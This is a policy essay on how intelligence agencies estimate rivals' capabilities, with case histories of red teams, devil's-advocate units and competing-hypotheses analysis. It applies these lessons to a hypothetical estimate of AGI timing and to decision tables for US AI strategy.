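After Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, it set up an office to argue against its own assessments. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, says that experienced officers whom the analysts respect run the office, and that their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers. The office also writes papers about sudden, dangerous changes that nobody expects. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo against the department's conclusions, but few do. Kuperwasser suggests that the official papers may already include the analysts' views, and says that senior officers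 don't hold such memos against anyone. But Kuperwasser ran the research division, and junior analysts might describe the risk of writing one differently.

A 2023 history of the office is more critical. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book by the Israeli security institute INSS, constant criticism sours relations with the analysts, and the critics can then lose touch with the discussions they are supposed to challenge. They also struggle to attack assessments that are vague or mix several arguments together. The office worked best when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief, which gives the chief a reason to hold back criticism. The book proposes judging the office by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretation, not by whether it turns out to be right. That standard is lenient, since an office could meet it without ever preventing a mistake.

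The critics have sometimes had the weaker case too. Before Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, the analysts warned that the armed group Hezbollah might become a severe threat to northern Israel, while the review office issued a more hopeful counter-analysis, according to the BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon*. Israel fought a war with Hezbollah in 2006, which supports the analysts' view.

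In September 2023, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit correctly warned four times in the three weeks before the October 7 attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were notes sent to decision makers across the military and the government. This account, reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, comes from a letter the officer wrote after the attack, but many people received the notes and could have contradicted it.

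The officer argued that Hamas had a motive to attack because it felt threatened by Israel's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. Junior analysts and border sentries had evidence about capability, because they had watched Hamas practice the attack. The two arguments would have been much harder to dismiss together. When one sergeant warned that the plan was no longer only on paper, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, found that such dissenters were outside any formal analytic process.

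Readers also had a reason to discount the notes, because disagreeing was the officer's job. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in five contains a serious mistake. If a colleague objects to 40 percent of the bad drafts and 10 percent of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a mistake from 20 to 50 percent. If an advocate objects to every draft, an objection leaves the chance at 20 percent, unless the arguments themselves are persuasive. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found a related effect in laboratory experiments published in 2001. People came up with more original thoughts about the problem when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced an assigned devil's advocate.

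Besides internal critics, the commission that investigated the 1973 failure recommended stronger analysis units in the Foreign Ministry and in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, so that the government would hear competing views. According to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, most of the commission's recommendations had no lasting effect because military intelligence resisted them and political leaders had little interest. A second agency might not have helped in 2023, since Shin Bet, the domestic security service, shared responsibility for assessing Gaza and also missed the signs.

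### The Americans and the Red Cell

American agencies had also failed to warn of the 1973 war, and William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, wanted an automatic way to challenge the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reports that General Daniel Graham, who later joined Team B, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. Colby's staff then asked current and former managers about making the role permanent.

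Most of the managers disliked the idea. Some said role-players drift toward extreme positions because everyone knows they are acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, apart from worry, with an objection the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for estimates, thought it rash to assume that majorities are always wrong. The staff noticed that the options most acceptable to the managers were the least likely to have any effect.

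In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which the agencies would appoint an advocate only for a paper that was unusually important, contained controversial judgments, or could do great harm if it was wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it. The criteria were sensible, and an estimate of when a rival will have AGI would meet all three.

The CIA created a permanent challenge group only after another failure. Two days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, its director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small unit outside the main analytical offices. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Tenet asked it to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Its papers were meant to provoke thought rather than give the agency's view. One from March 2003 considered what would happen if Saddam Hussein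 accepted exile.

Marchio calls the Red Cell a success, but its papers cannot be scored for accuracy because they are not meant to be right. The unit was a year old when the agencies wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate, and it did not prevent the estimate's errors. The commission that investigated those errors asked for more formal contrarian groups with a license to be "troublesome", and it warned against groups that only argue for a harder line, as Team B had.

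Officials can ignore a red team even when it produces hard evidence. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw airline security, formed a team of six or seven experts who tried to carry weapons and explosives past airport screeners and consistently succeeded. In an interview about his book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko says the agency did little to make the airlines improve. No one was required to respond to the team's findings, though they were far less debatable than a judgment about a foreign government's plans.

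### Several estimates of one compound

In the spring of 2011, American officials had to judge from circumstantial evidence whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Several groups assessed the evidence independently, and the Red Cell wrote alternative analyses. According to the public radio station WUSF (2014), the CIA's lead analyst was 90 or 95 percent sure he was there, its deputy director about 60 percent, and some others about 40 percent.

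This did catch one error, since a president who heard only from the lead analyst would have thought the case nearly certain. But nobody combined the differing estimates into one. President Obama told the meeting it was 50-50, "a flip of the coin", and later put the odds at 55-45. *The Point Of Probabilities*, by the economist Kay, quotes Obama's complaint that the officials had offered "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and little useful information. Kay thinks Obama was accepting that he had to decide before anyone could know, rather than really estimating the odds at one half.

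Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure with no logical loss. If Obama had trusted estimates of 95, 60 and 40 percent equally, that figure would have been 65 percent. A confidence level showing how far new information might move the figure would also have helped him choose between acting and waiting for better evidence.

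Bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, so the lead analyst's estimate was the closest. But one case isn't enough to show that the lead analyst had weighed the evidence better than the doubters.

### Competing hypotheses on paper

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, remembered the 1976 exercise as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". The method Heuer devised, the analysis of competing hypotheses, needs no rival team. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most in its favor. Applied to Iraq's aluminum tubes, it might look like this:

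| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted high-strength aluminum | fits | fits |
| Tubes matched rockets that Iraq had declared | doubtful | fits |
| Iraq's tests did not suit centrifuges | does not fit | fits |
| Iraq made little effort to hide the purchases | does not fit | fits |

The table shows why the method appeals to agencies. The high-strength aluminum, which impressed most analysts in 2002, fits both explanations, so it can't help analysts choose between them. But the result depends on how analysts mark the boxes, and those who dismissed the rockets as a cover story could have marked every row as fitting centrifuges.

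Dhami and colleagues point out that the method can also depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, when some explanations were much more likely than others to begin with. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that China has a secret crash program to build AGI. A leading laboratory then stops publishing its research. The analyst thinks the chance of this is 80 percent if there is a crash program and 20 percent if there is not. On the matrix, the evidence fits a crash program and counts against the alternative. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a crash program is 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17 percent. That is more than triple the original estimate, but it is still much more likely that there is no crash program.

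The matrix also treats each row as independent evidence, so several reports from Curveball, the refugee whose story misled analysts before the Iraq war, would have counted several times.

Intelligence agencies taught the method for years with little testing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just trained in the method and to others from the same cohort who had not. The untrained group was slightly more accurate, and its probabilities were more consistent with one another. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent.

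*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a second paper on the same experiment, examined how the fifty analysts had worked. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and they were less likely to use information about how common each possibility was. Because the two papers describe the same people, they count as one negative result. Karvetski and Mandel report a separate one in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave participants evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and the method again brought no advantage.

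The main purpose of analysis of competing hypotheses is to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the method's standard matrix did not reduce the bias, but a matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns did. In their second study, most of the military analysts they tested did not show the bias. If that holds more widely, agencies have been using the method to correct a bias that many analysts don't have.

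These experiments used short, artificial problems with a known answer, and one person worked on each. An agency might still benefit if the matrix makes a team write down its reasoning, so that a supervisor can spot a weak row. The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) examined real intelligence papers. Those that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others, but some did not make their key assumptions or logic clear. A broader range is useful, but it does not show that the papers were more accurate. The study also found that American agencies do not systematically evaluate the techniques, and it called for controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

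No technique gives analysts knowledge of their subject. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods don't help an analyst understand how a foreign political system works or what a report from inside it means. An analyst who doesn't know that the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI" can misclassify a Politburo statement that uses it, however carefully they draw the matrix.

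### An exchange about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why instead of writing rival papers. A forecasting tournament the year before had shown that AI experts were far more worried about AI than superforecasters. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people took part in the follow-up. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

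The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts. The median expert spent 31 hours on the project and the median superforecaster 80, but neither group moved substantially toward the other. Matthews, a journalist who covered the study, concluded that the dispute did not come from a lack of information or exposure to the other side. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle an estimate by having two teams debate it, as the CIA did with Team A and Team B in 1976.

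The exchange did better at locating the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to a top crux would narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. They mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030, which no early indicator could settle.

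The two groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that the groups disagree partly about timing. But this question also counted harms short of extinction, such as a large fall in population, so timing alone may not explain why their estimates were closer.

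The sample was small, at 22 people, and the organizers chose people who strongly disagreed, so they learned little about anyone in between. A disagreement about when AGI will arrive may also be easier to narrow than one about human extinction, because more of the relevant events will happen soon. An agency could test this with little effort by asking its most and least confident analysts to agree on the cruxes before anyone drafts the key judgments.

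## What the cases share, and how an AGI estimate could be written

To agree on the cruxes of an AGI estimate, analysts at different agencies need to know where intelligence estimates usually go wrong. American analysts have both overestimated and underestimated rivals, and new evidence corrected them more often than better arguments did.

| Case | Question | Error | Main cause | Who gained | What corrected it |
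|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942–44 | How close is Germany? | too close | ability taken for effort | Manhattan Project | captured letters |
| Soviet bomb, 1946–49 | When will Moscow have one? | too late | old uranium surveys, American pace | defenders of the US monopoly | radioactive debris |
| Bomber gap, 1955–58 | How many heavy bombers? | too many | factory space taken for plans | Air Force | tail numbers, U-2 photographs |
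| Missile gap, 1957–61 | How many ICBMs? | too many | "could" read as "will" | Air Force, Democrats in 1960 | satellite photographs |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1963–66 | How many more? | too few | American theory of deterrence | nobody obvious | the launchers the Soviets built |
| Team B, 1976 | What does Moscow want? | too alarming | a panel chosen for one view | critics of détente | events, later Soviet records |
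| New missile states, 1995–99 | When could one hit the United States? | 1995 right but too certain, 1998 hard to score | start date left open | both sides of the missile defense debate | flight tests |
| Iraq, 2002 | Is Iraq rearming? | saw weapons that did not exist | finding nothing did not count | advocates of war | search after the invasion |
| Iran, 2007 | Is Iran building a bomb? | largely right, widely misread | definition in a footnote | opponents of a war | officials' later explanations |

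### Patterns and exceptions

The most common mistake was to treat what a rival could do as what it intended to do. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) found the same mistake in early forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons. Until China's first test in 1964, forecasters concentrated on industrial countries that had the technology, and most of those countries never built a bomb. Forecasters had listed every country that did build one as a suspect, but they were often wrong about the date. They missed China's progress, expected India's first test much earlier than it came, and were surprised when India tested again in 1998. Forecasting AGI may be similar, since the likely countries are already obvious but the date is uncertain.

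Analysts who judged other countries by their own, a practice called mirror imaging, made errors in both directions. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls one version of this practice "industrial hubris". The American timetable made the Soviet bomb look distant, American production methods made the Soviet bomber force look huge, and the American theory of deterrence made the later missile buildup look small. An analyst therefore can't correct for mirror imaging by always adding or subtracting a few years.

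Large errors also tended to follow errors in the opposite direction. Americans overestimated the German bomb program and underestimated the Soviet one, then overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, underestimated missiles in the 1960s and overestimated them from 1974. In at least two cases, the earlier mistake helped cause the later one. Groves judged Soviet industry by Germany's failure, and analysts who had missed Iraq's nuclear progress in 1990 were too suspicious in 2002. Mandel and Tetlock think that agencies' training encourages this, because it tries to reduce a bias without first measuring which way analysts lean. Americans who underestimated Chinese AI before DeepSeek's R1 may now overestimate it.

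Summaries often left out or shortened dissents. Few people acted on the Army's 1960 footnote about missing Soviet missiles, and the CIA's public paper on Iraq reduced the State Department's objections to a phrase. But dissenters were not always right, so readers need to know the reason for a dissent to judge it. The Air Force was badly wrong about Soviet missiles in September 1961, and the State Department had sided with the higher forecasts a year earlier.

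Somebody usually gained from the error, though that doesn't prove they caused it. The low missile forecasts of the 1960s didn't obviously benefit anyone, and Yusuf found no case in which agencies adjusted their forecasts of nuclear proliferation to suit a government's policy.

The CIA economists' case against the bomber estimates and the Army's argument about missing missiles were both right before the photographs arrived, but they persuaded few people until then. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet Union because several agencies shared the work. This can't be the whole explanation, because Groves's team could follow an army into Germany and search offices there, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Groves also made one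 of the worst forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Bringing the evidence together helps, but putting one person in charge of it doesn't guarantee good judgment.

### Famous failures are a biased sample

Historians studied most of these cases because something went wrong. In the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, a veteran analyst writes that the public rarely hears about failures to foresee good news. The agencies' failure to consider that the Soviet Union might weaken is one of the few well-known examples.

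Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that American agencies have never systematically scored their estimates, so nobody can say how typical the failures are. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, members of Congress criticized the agencies for not foreseeing them, although most people, including leaders in the region, had also failed to. The agencies had no track record of their other Middle East forecasts to offer in reply.

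Researchers who have checked nuclear estimates against outcomes find a much better record than the famous cases suggest. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Western agencies' Cold War estimates of nuclear programs, reported on Good Authority that American and British judgments were correct well over 90 percent of the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers nearly 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and about 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. These figures may overstate the agencies' skill, since most countries never try to build a bomb and it is easy to be right about them.

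The researchers disagree about the direction of the remaining errors. Bollfrass found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that another political scientist, Alexander Montgomery-Amo, sees a decades-long pattern of exaggeration. They may disagree partly because they counted different things, since agencies can exaggerate how many countries will seek a bomb and still underestimate the progress of those that do. An official therefore has no good reason to adjust every estimate of a rival in the same direction.

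Bollfrass also found that agencies were less accurate about large, complex programs and those that relied on imports, and more accurate where international inspectors were present. If the same holds for AI, China is hard to assess, because its AI industry is large and uses chips that it imports or rents abroad. But China's open-weight models partly make up for the lack of inspectors, because anyone can examine them.

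### Where AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. The differences they commonly note are that private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes quickly, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because the differences can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

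During the missile gap, the U.S. government could count its own missiles, but now it can't routinely see American companies' internal evidence on AI. Government testers can, however, run a rival's released models, whereas American analysts couldn't test a Soviet missile in 1957.

Analysts also have no agreed event to put a date on. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, suggest watching instead for the "runway", the point when researchers have divided the remaining work on AGI into well-defined problems, so that a government could finish it within a few years by spending enough money. By 1942, physicists knew which problems they had to solve to build an atomic bomb. They did not know in 1932, so the United States could not have built one by 1935 however much it spent.

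A government can misjudge this point. Levin and Maas cite an American military program that spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI, long before the science was ready. In 2020 they thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had raised several billion dollars a year. Investment has since grown far beyond that. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about eight times the annual budget that Levin and Maas imagined for a government sprint. Much of that money pays for running existing products, so it doesn't prove that AGI is within reach. But a government program would now add proportionately less to what companies are already doing.

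Levin and Maas also explain how an estimate could speed up a race. While AGI seems distant, governments gain little by abandoning cooperation. Once they believe a few years of heavy spending would produce it, each has a reason to start before its rival does. An estimate could create that belief even if it was wrong. Garthoff complains in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that Cold War estimators treated Soviet intentions as fixed and almost never considered that Soviet programs might partly be reactions to American ones.

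Sarma and colleagues give a more benign example of a forecast affecting events. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, and chipmakers then used it as a schedule because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. A forecast date for AGI could influence companies and governments in the same way, so estimators should say which policies their dates assume.

### A specimen estimate

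The page below shows what such an estimate might look like. Its probabilities, test and dissent are all hypothetical. The estimate goes beyond an ordinary National Intelligence Estimate because it covers American companies, so the intelligence agencies would have to write it with the government's AI testers.

---

**ILLUSTRATIVE ESTIMATE, December 2026**

**Question.** When will any developer have AGI, and when will a Chinese developer have it?

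**Definition.** A system is AGI if it completes at least 90 percent of 500 unpublished work assignments as well as experienced professionals do, at no greater cost. Testers drew the assignments from 50 mainly non-physical occupations and fixed the list in November 2026. Professionals grade the work without knowing whether a person or a system did it. AGI arrives when a system first passes, even if its developer never releases it. If testers can't obtain a system, the agencies judge whether it would pass.

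**Probabilities.** These assume that the United States neither halts AI development nor starts a national AGI program.

| By the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer has AGI | 15% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| A Chinese developer has AGI | 5% | 25% | 55% | 75% |

There is a 15 percent chance that a Chinese developer will be first.

**China's intentions.** There is a 10 percent chance that Beijing is already funding a national program to build AGI. If it isn't, there is a 20 percent chance that it will start one by the end of 2028, or a 50 percent chance if the United States announces its own program.

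**Missing evidence.** We have found no sign of a Chinese national program. If one existed, we would have had about a 60 percent chance of finding it by now.

**Confidence.** We have low confidence in the dates, because nobody has forecast a comparable event and companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up research. We have moderate confidence in the gap between the countries, because we can test China's released models but not its unreleased ones. We have low confidence about Beijing's intentions, because most of our evidence comes from public documents.

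**Dissent.** The State Department's intelligence bureau puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 15 percent. It expects AI to remain weak at work whose results are hard to check. It would raise its figure to 30 percent if a system passed half the assignments by the end of 2027.

**Indicators.** We will score these in January 2028.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | Judgment affected | If it happens | If it doesn't |
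|---|---|---|---|---|
| The length of task AI can complete keeps doubling at least every six months | 60% | AGI by the end of 2030, now 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Outside evaluators find that progress at a leading company has doubled in speed again | 25% | AGI by the end of 2030, now 35% | 65% | 25% |
| The best released Chinese model comes within two months of the best American one on unpublished tests | 25% | China first, now 15% | 30% | 10% |
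| DeepSeek and Moonshot both stop releasing their best models' weights | 20% | Beijing already has a program, now 10% | 30% | 5% |

**Revision.** We will revise this estimate every three months, and within two weeks of any event in the table.

---

### What each line guards against

The definition comes first because many readers of the 2007 Iran estimate missed the footnote that explained what "program" meant. Analysts could score a forecast that uses this definition, unlike von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning. Keeping the list of assignments fixed prevents the definition from changing between estimates, as it did in the 1999 missile estimate. The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and a system could pass while failing at some important kinds of work. But analysts who disagree about the threshold would at least know what they disagree about.

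Giving four dates makes it harder for an official to remember only one year. The 2045 figures deserve the least weight. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes a small set of 10- and 25-year forecasts about things that change slowly, such as national borders and the number of nuclear states. These questions test long-range skill more fairly than asking who will be president in 25 years. But AI changes much faster than borders do, so even good results on them would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an AGI date.

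The estimate treats the technology, China's progress and Beijing's intentions separately, which guards against the confusion over the Rumsfeld Commission's five-year figure. The assumption about American policy guards against treating a rival's plans as fixed. An official who read that an American program would raise the chance of a Chinese one from 20 to 50 percent would know that the announcement itself carried a risk, and could decide whether to accept it.

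The line on missing evidence guards against the reasoning that analysts used about Iraq, and that General Keegan used about missiles hidden in monasteries. If analysts say how likely they were to find a program that existed, then finding nothing has to lower their estimate. Suppose they had started with a 22 percent chance that Beijing had a program. There was a 40 percent chance of missing a program that existed, so finding nothing lowers the figure to 0.22 × 0.4 ÷ (0.22 × 0.4 + 0.78), or about 10 percent.

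Each judgment has its own confidence level, unlike the two halves of the 2002 judgment on Iraq's nuclear program. The official standards require sentences on confidence to leave out probabilities, and these do. The dissent appears on the same page as the judgment it disputes, unlike the State Department's 2002 doubts about African uranium. The dissent also includes a number, a reason and the evidence that would change the dissenters' minds.

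The indicators guard against analysts treating every outcome as support for their view, as Pipes did when he explained away the decline in Soviet boasts. The possible revisions to an estimate, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to today's estimate. The first event in the table has a 60 percent chance of occurring, which would raise the estimate for 2030 to 45 percent, and a 40 percent chance of not occurring, which would lower it to 20. The average is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 20 = 35 percent, the current estimate. If analysts expect their estimate to rise whatever happens, they should raise it now. Officials also can't add the two shifts for AGI by 2030, because faster research would probably lengthen the tasks that AI can complete, so adding them would count much of the same evidence twice.

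None of the indicators triggers a policy automatically. Sarma and colleagues caution against such "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single result changed policy much. People argue about what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Stating how much each indicator would change a probability at least narrows the disagreement.

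The revision schedule is there because corrections have been slow to reach the people who needed them, as happened with the bomber forecasts after the U-2 flights.

### Which practices earn their cost

Getting better evidence should come first, although it is the most expensive step. Satellites and searches corrected estimates that years of argument had not corrected. Testing Chinese models is fairly cheap, and the government already does it. It has a greater need for routine access to American companies' data on how much AI is speeding up their research, because that data bears most directly on when AGI will arrive.

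Changes to the wording would bring the most benefit for the effort. Adding a written definition of AGI, percentages in the text and a dissent with its own number would take a few days of argument among the agencies. Experiments support including percentages. None has tested the effect of a clear AGI definition, but nobody can score a forecast without one.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that agencies could score their estimates without changing how they write them. The best historical evidence that feedback helps is in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which finds that American assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. The study attributes this to learning from early failures, although analysts also had better evidence by then. A few forecasts aren't enough to distinguish skill from luck, so an AGI estimate would need dozens of indicators,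 many more than the four in the specimen.

Scoring would also show which kind of training people need. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) deals with overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, but the Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study were too cautious. A general warning against overconfidence could help officials but make analysts like these even more cautious.

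Agencies should also have analysts make their forecasts separately, before they meet, and then average the forecasts. This takes about an hour per analyst. A prediction market, in which people trade on the outcomes of events, would be more complicated and has no proven advantage. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on an earlier comparison, found that people who read the relevant reports and then made their own forecasts did marginally better than the agencies' market.

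Looking for cruxes is worth the time on a question this important. The exchange about AI risk didn't end in agreement, but analysts who disagree about AGI could use the same method to identify the indicators that the estimate needs anyway.

A red team is worth having if it has a specific job. It could work out how Beijing would hide an AGI program and how long the program would stay secret, which would give the analysts a basis for the 60 percent figure on missing evidence. A permanent devil's advocate would add less, because readers discount objections from someone whose job is to object.

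Rival teams cost more and can do harm, as in 1976. They would be justified only if the organizers avoided the flaws of that exercise by having both teams forecast the same events and choosing members with a range of views. The analysis of competing hypotheses comes last, since tests have found no gain in accuracy from it. An agency should leave it to analysts who find the matrix useful and use the training time to teach probability instead.

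## National strategy when the arrival date stays uncertain

Even a well-written estimate would leave a president unsure when AGI will arrive. The specimen estimate gives a 35 percent chance by the end of 2030, and its dissenters put the figure at 15 percent. Many decisions about AI don't depend on which figure is right, so officials could avoid a lot of argument by first working out which decisions depend on the date.

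### Sorting the decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | How hard it is to undo | What officials most need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI laboratories from theft and sabotage | on any timeline | easy | how the attackers get in |
| Build the government's capacity to test AI | on any timeline | easy | which abilities are dangerous |
| Restrict chip sales to China | mainly if AGI is near | fairly hard, since China builds its own industry in response | how soon AGI will come, and how much computing power it needs |
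| Start a crash program | only if AGI is near | hard, since rivals may start their own | the date, and the rival's plans |
| End talks with China | if Beijing would exploit them | hard, since trust is slow to rebuild | whether Beijing keeps agreements |
| Sabotage a rival's project | only if the rival is about to gain a decisive lead | very hard | how far the rival has got |

AI laboratories are worth protecting even if AGI is decades away, because current models can already do serious damage when used for hacking. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them, though outsiders can't check that claim.

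*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol where about 80 officials, researchers and company staff discussed AGI. Participants thought that AGI forecasts had been unreliable, although experts' dates had kept getting earlier. They preferred "no-regrets" steps that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as independent government testing, war games and regular information-sharing with AI companies. Many doubted that the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organize and pay for the meeting, so the participants may have been more worried than most officials. The term "no-regrets" is slightly too strong, because an agency that hires AI testers can't spend that money on something else.

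The case for chip controls depends much more on when AGI arrives. The controls slow Chinese developers now but also give China a reason to make its own chips, which will matter more later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes this argument for loosening the controls. Its premise that AI progress has levelled off now looks wrong, but someone who expected AGI in 2050 could still reasonably make the argument.

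### A worked example

The losses in the next table are invented. Each one combines everything a president might care about, including money and the risk of war, into a single number, where lower is better. The last three columns show the expected loss for three chances of AGI by the end of 2030.

| Choice | Loss if AGI comes by 2030 | Loss if it comes later | At 15% | At 35% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
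| Protect the laboratories | 40 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 33 |
| Leave them as they are | 100 | 40 | 49 | 61 | 79 |
| Start a crash program | 60 | 40 | 43 | 47 | 53 |
| Start no program | 80 | 20 | 29 | 41 | 59 |

At 35 percent, for example, the expected loss from starting no program is 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 20 = 41.

Protecting the laboratories leads to a smaller loss whenever AGI arrives, so no estimate could change that choice. The crash program is better only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 50 percent. The president would reject it at either 35 or 15 percent, so the agencies' disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. One of the specimen's indicators, the length of task that AI can complete, wouldn't affect it either, because it could raise the estimate only to 45 percent. But if outside evaluators found that progress at a leading company had doubled in speed again, the estimate would rise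 to 65 percent and the president should start the program. Agencies short of time should look for that evidence first.

Views about the stakes can matter more than views about the date. Suppose the president decides that having no program if AGI came early would be disastrous, and raises the estimated loss from 80 to 120. The crash program is then the better choice at any chance of early arrival above 25 percent, including 35 percent. Two advisers who agree about when AGI will arrive may still disagree about a crash program because they disagree about what happens to the country that gets AGI second.

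The decision to sabotage depends on a different probability, that a particular rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Suppose sabotage causes a loss of 60 if the rival is about to gain that lead, and 80 if it isn't, because the president has then started a conflict needlessly. Holding back causes a loss of 100 in the first case and none in the second. Sabotage is better only if the president is more than two-thirds sure that the rival is about to gain the lead. Even a perfect forecast that someone would build AGI in 2029 couldn't provide that confidence, because the builder might not be that rival.

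### Planning for the worst, or for surprise

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that policymakers saw many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But policymakers mostly failed to plan for the most difficult events those trends could produce, and then had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare now for AI crises that could come this decade, whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress.

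Cold War estimators also assumed the worst, but they built their caution into the forecast. Officials can plan for an event while still estimating that it is unlikely. A bigger difficulty is that a president who is told to assume the worst still has to decide which outcome is worst. The fear that China will get AGI first is a reason to go faster, while the fear of losing control of AI, or of a war over data centers, is a reason to hold back.

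In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued that long-range predictions about national security fail so often that planners should expect failure. He advised them to favor adaptable equipment, make shorter commitments and delay decisions that can wait.

In the example above, this would mean preparing a crash program without starting it, by choosing sites, signing standby contracts and deciding who would be in charge. Suppose the loss from preparing is 64 if AGI comes by 2030, since the program starts a little late, and 24 if it comes later. At a 35 percent chance of AGI by 2030, the expected loss is 38, lower than for starting now (47) or doing nothing (41). Preparing remains the best choice when that chance is anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, so the president would not need nearly as precise an estimate.

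But this works only if the government can move quickly once it decides to. If a late start raised the first loss from 64 to 76, preparing would not beat the other choices at any probability. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and a laboratory can't protect a model after someone has stolen it. Danzig's advice is therefore strongest for contracts and legal authority, which officials can arrange in advance, and weakest for things that take years to build. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that a country competing in AI should make resilience a core part of its strategy.

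### The Two Moonshots exercise

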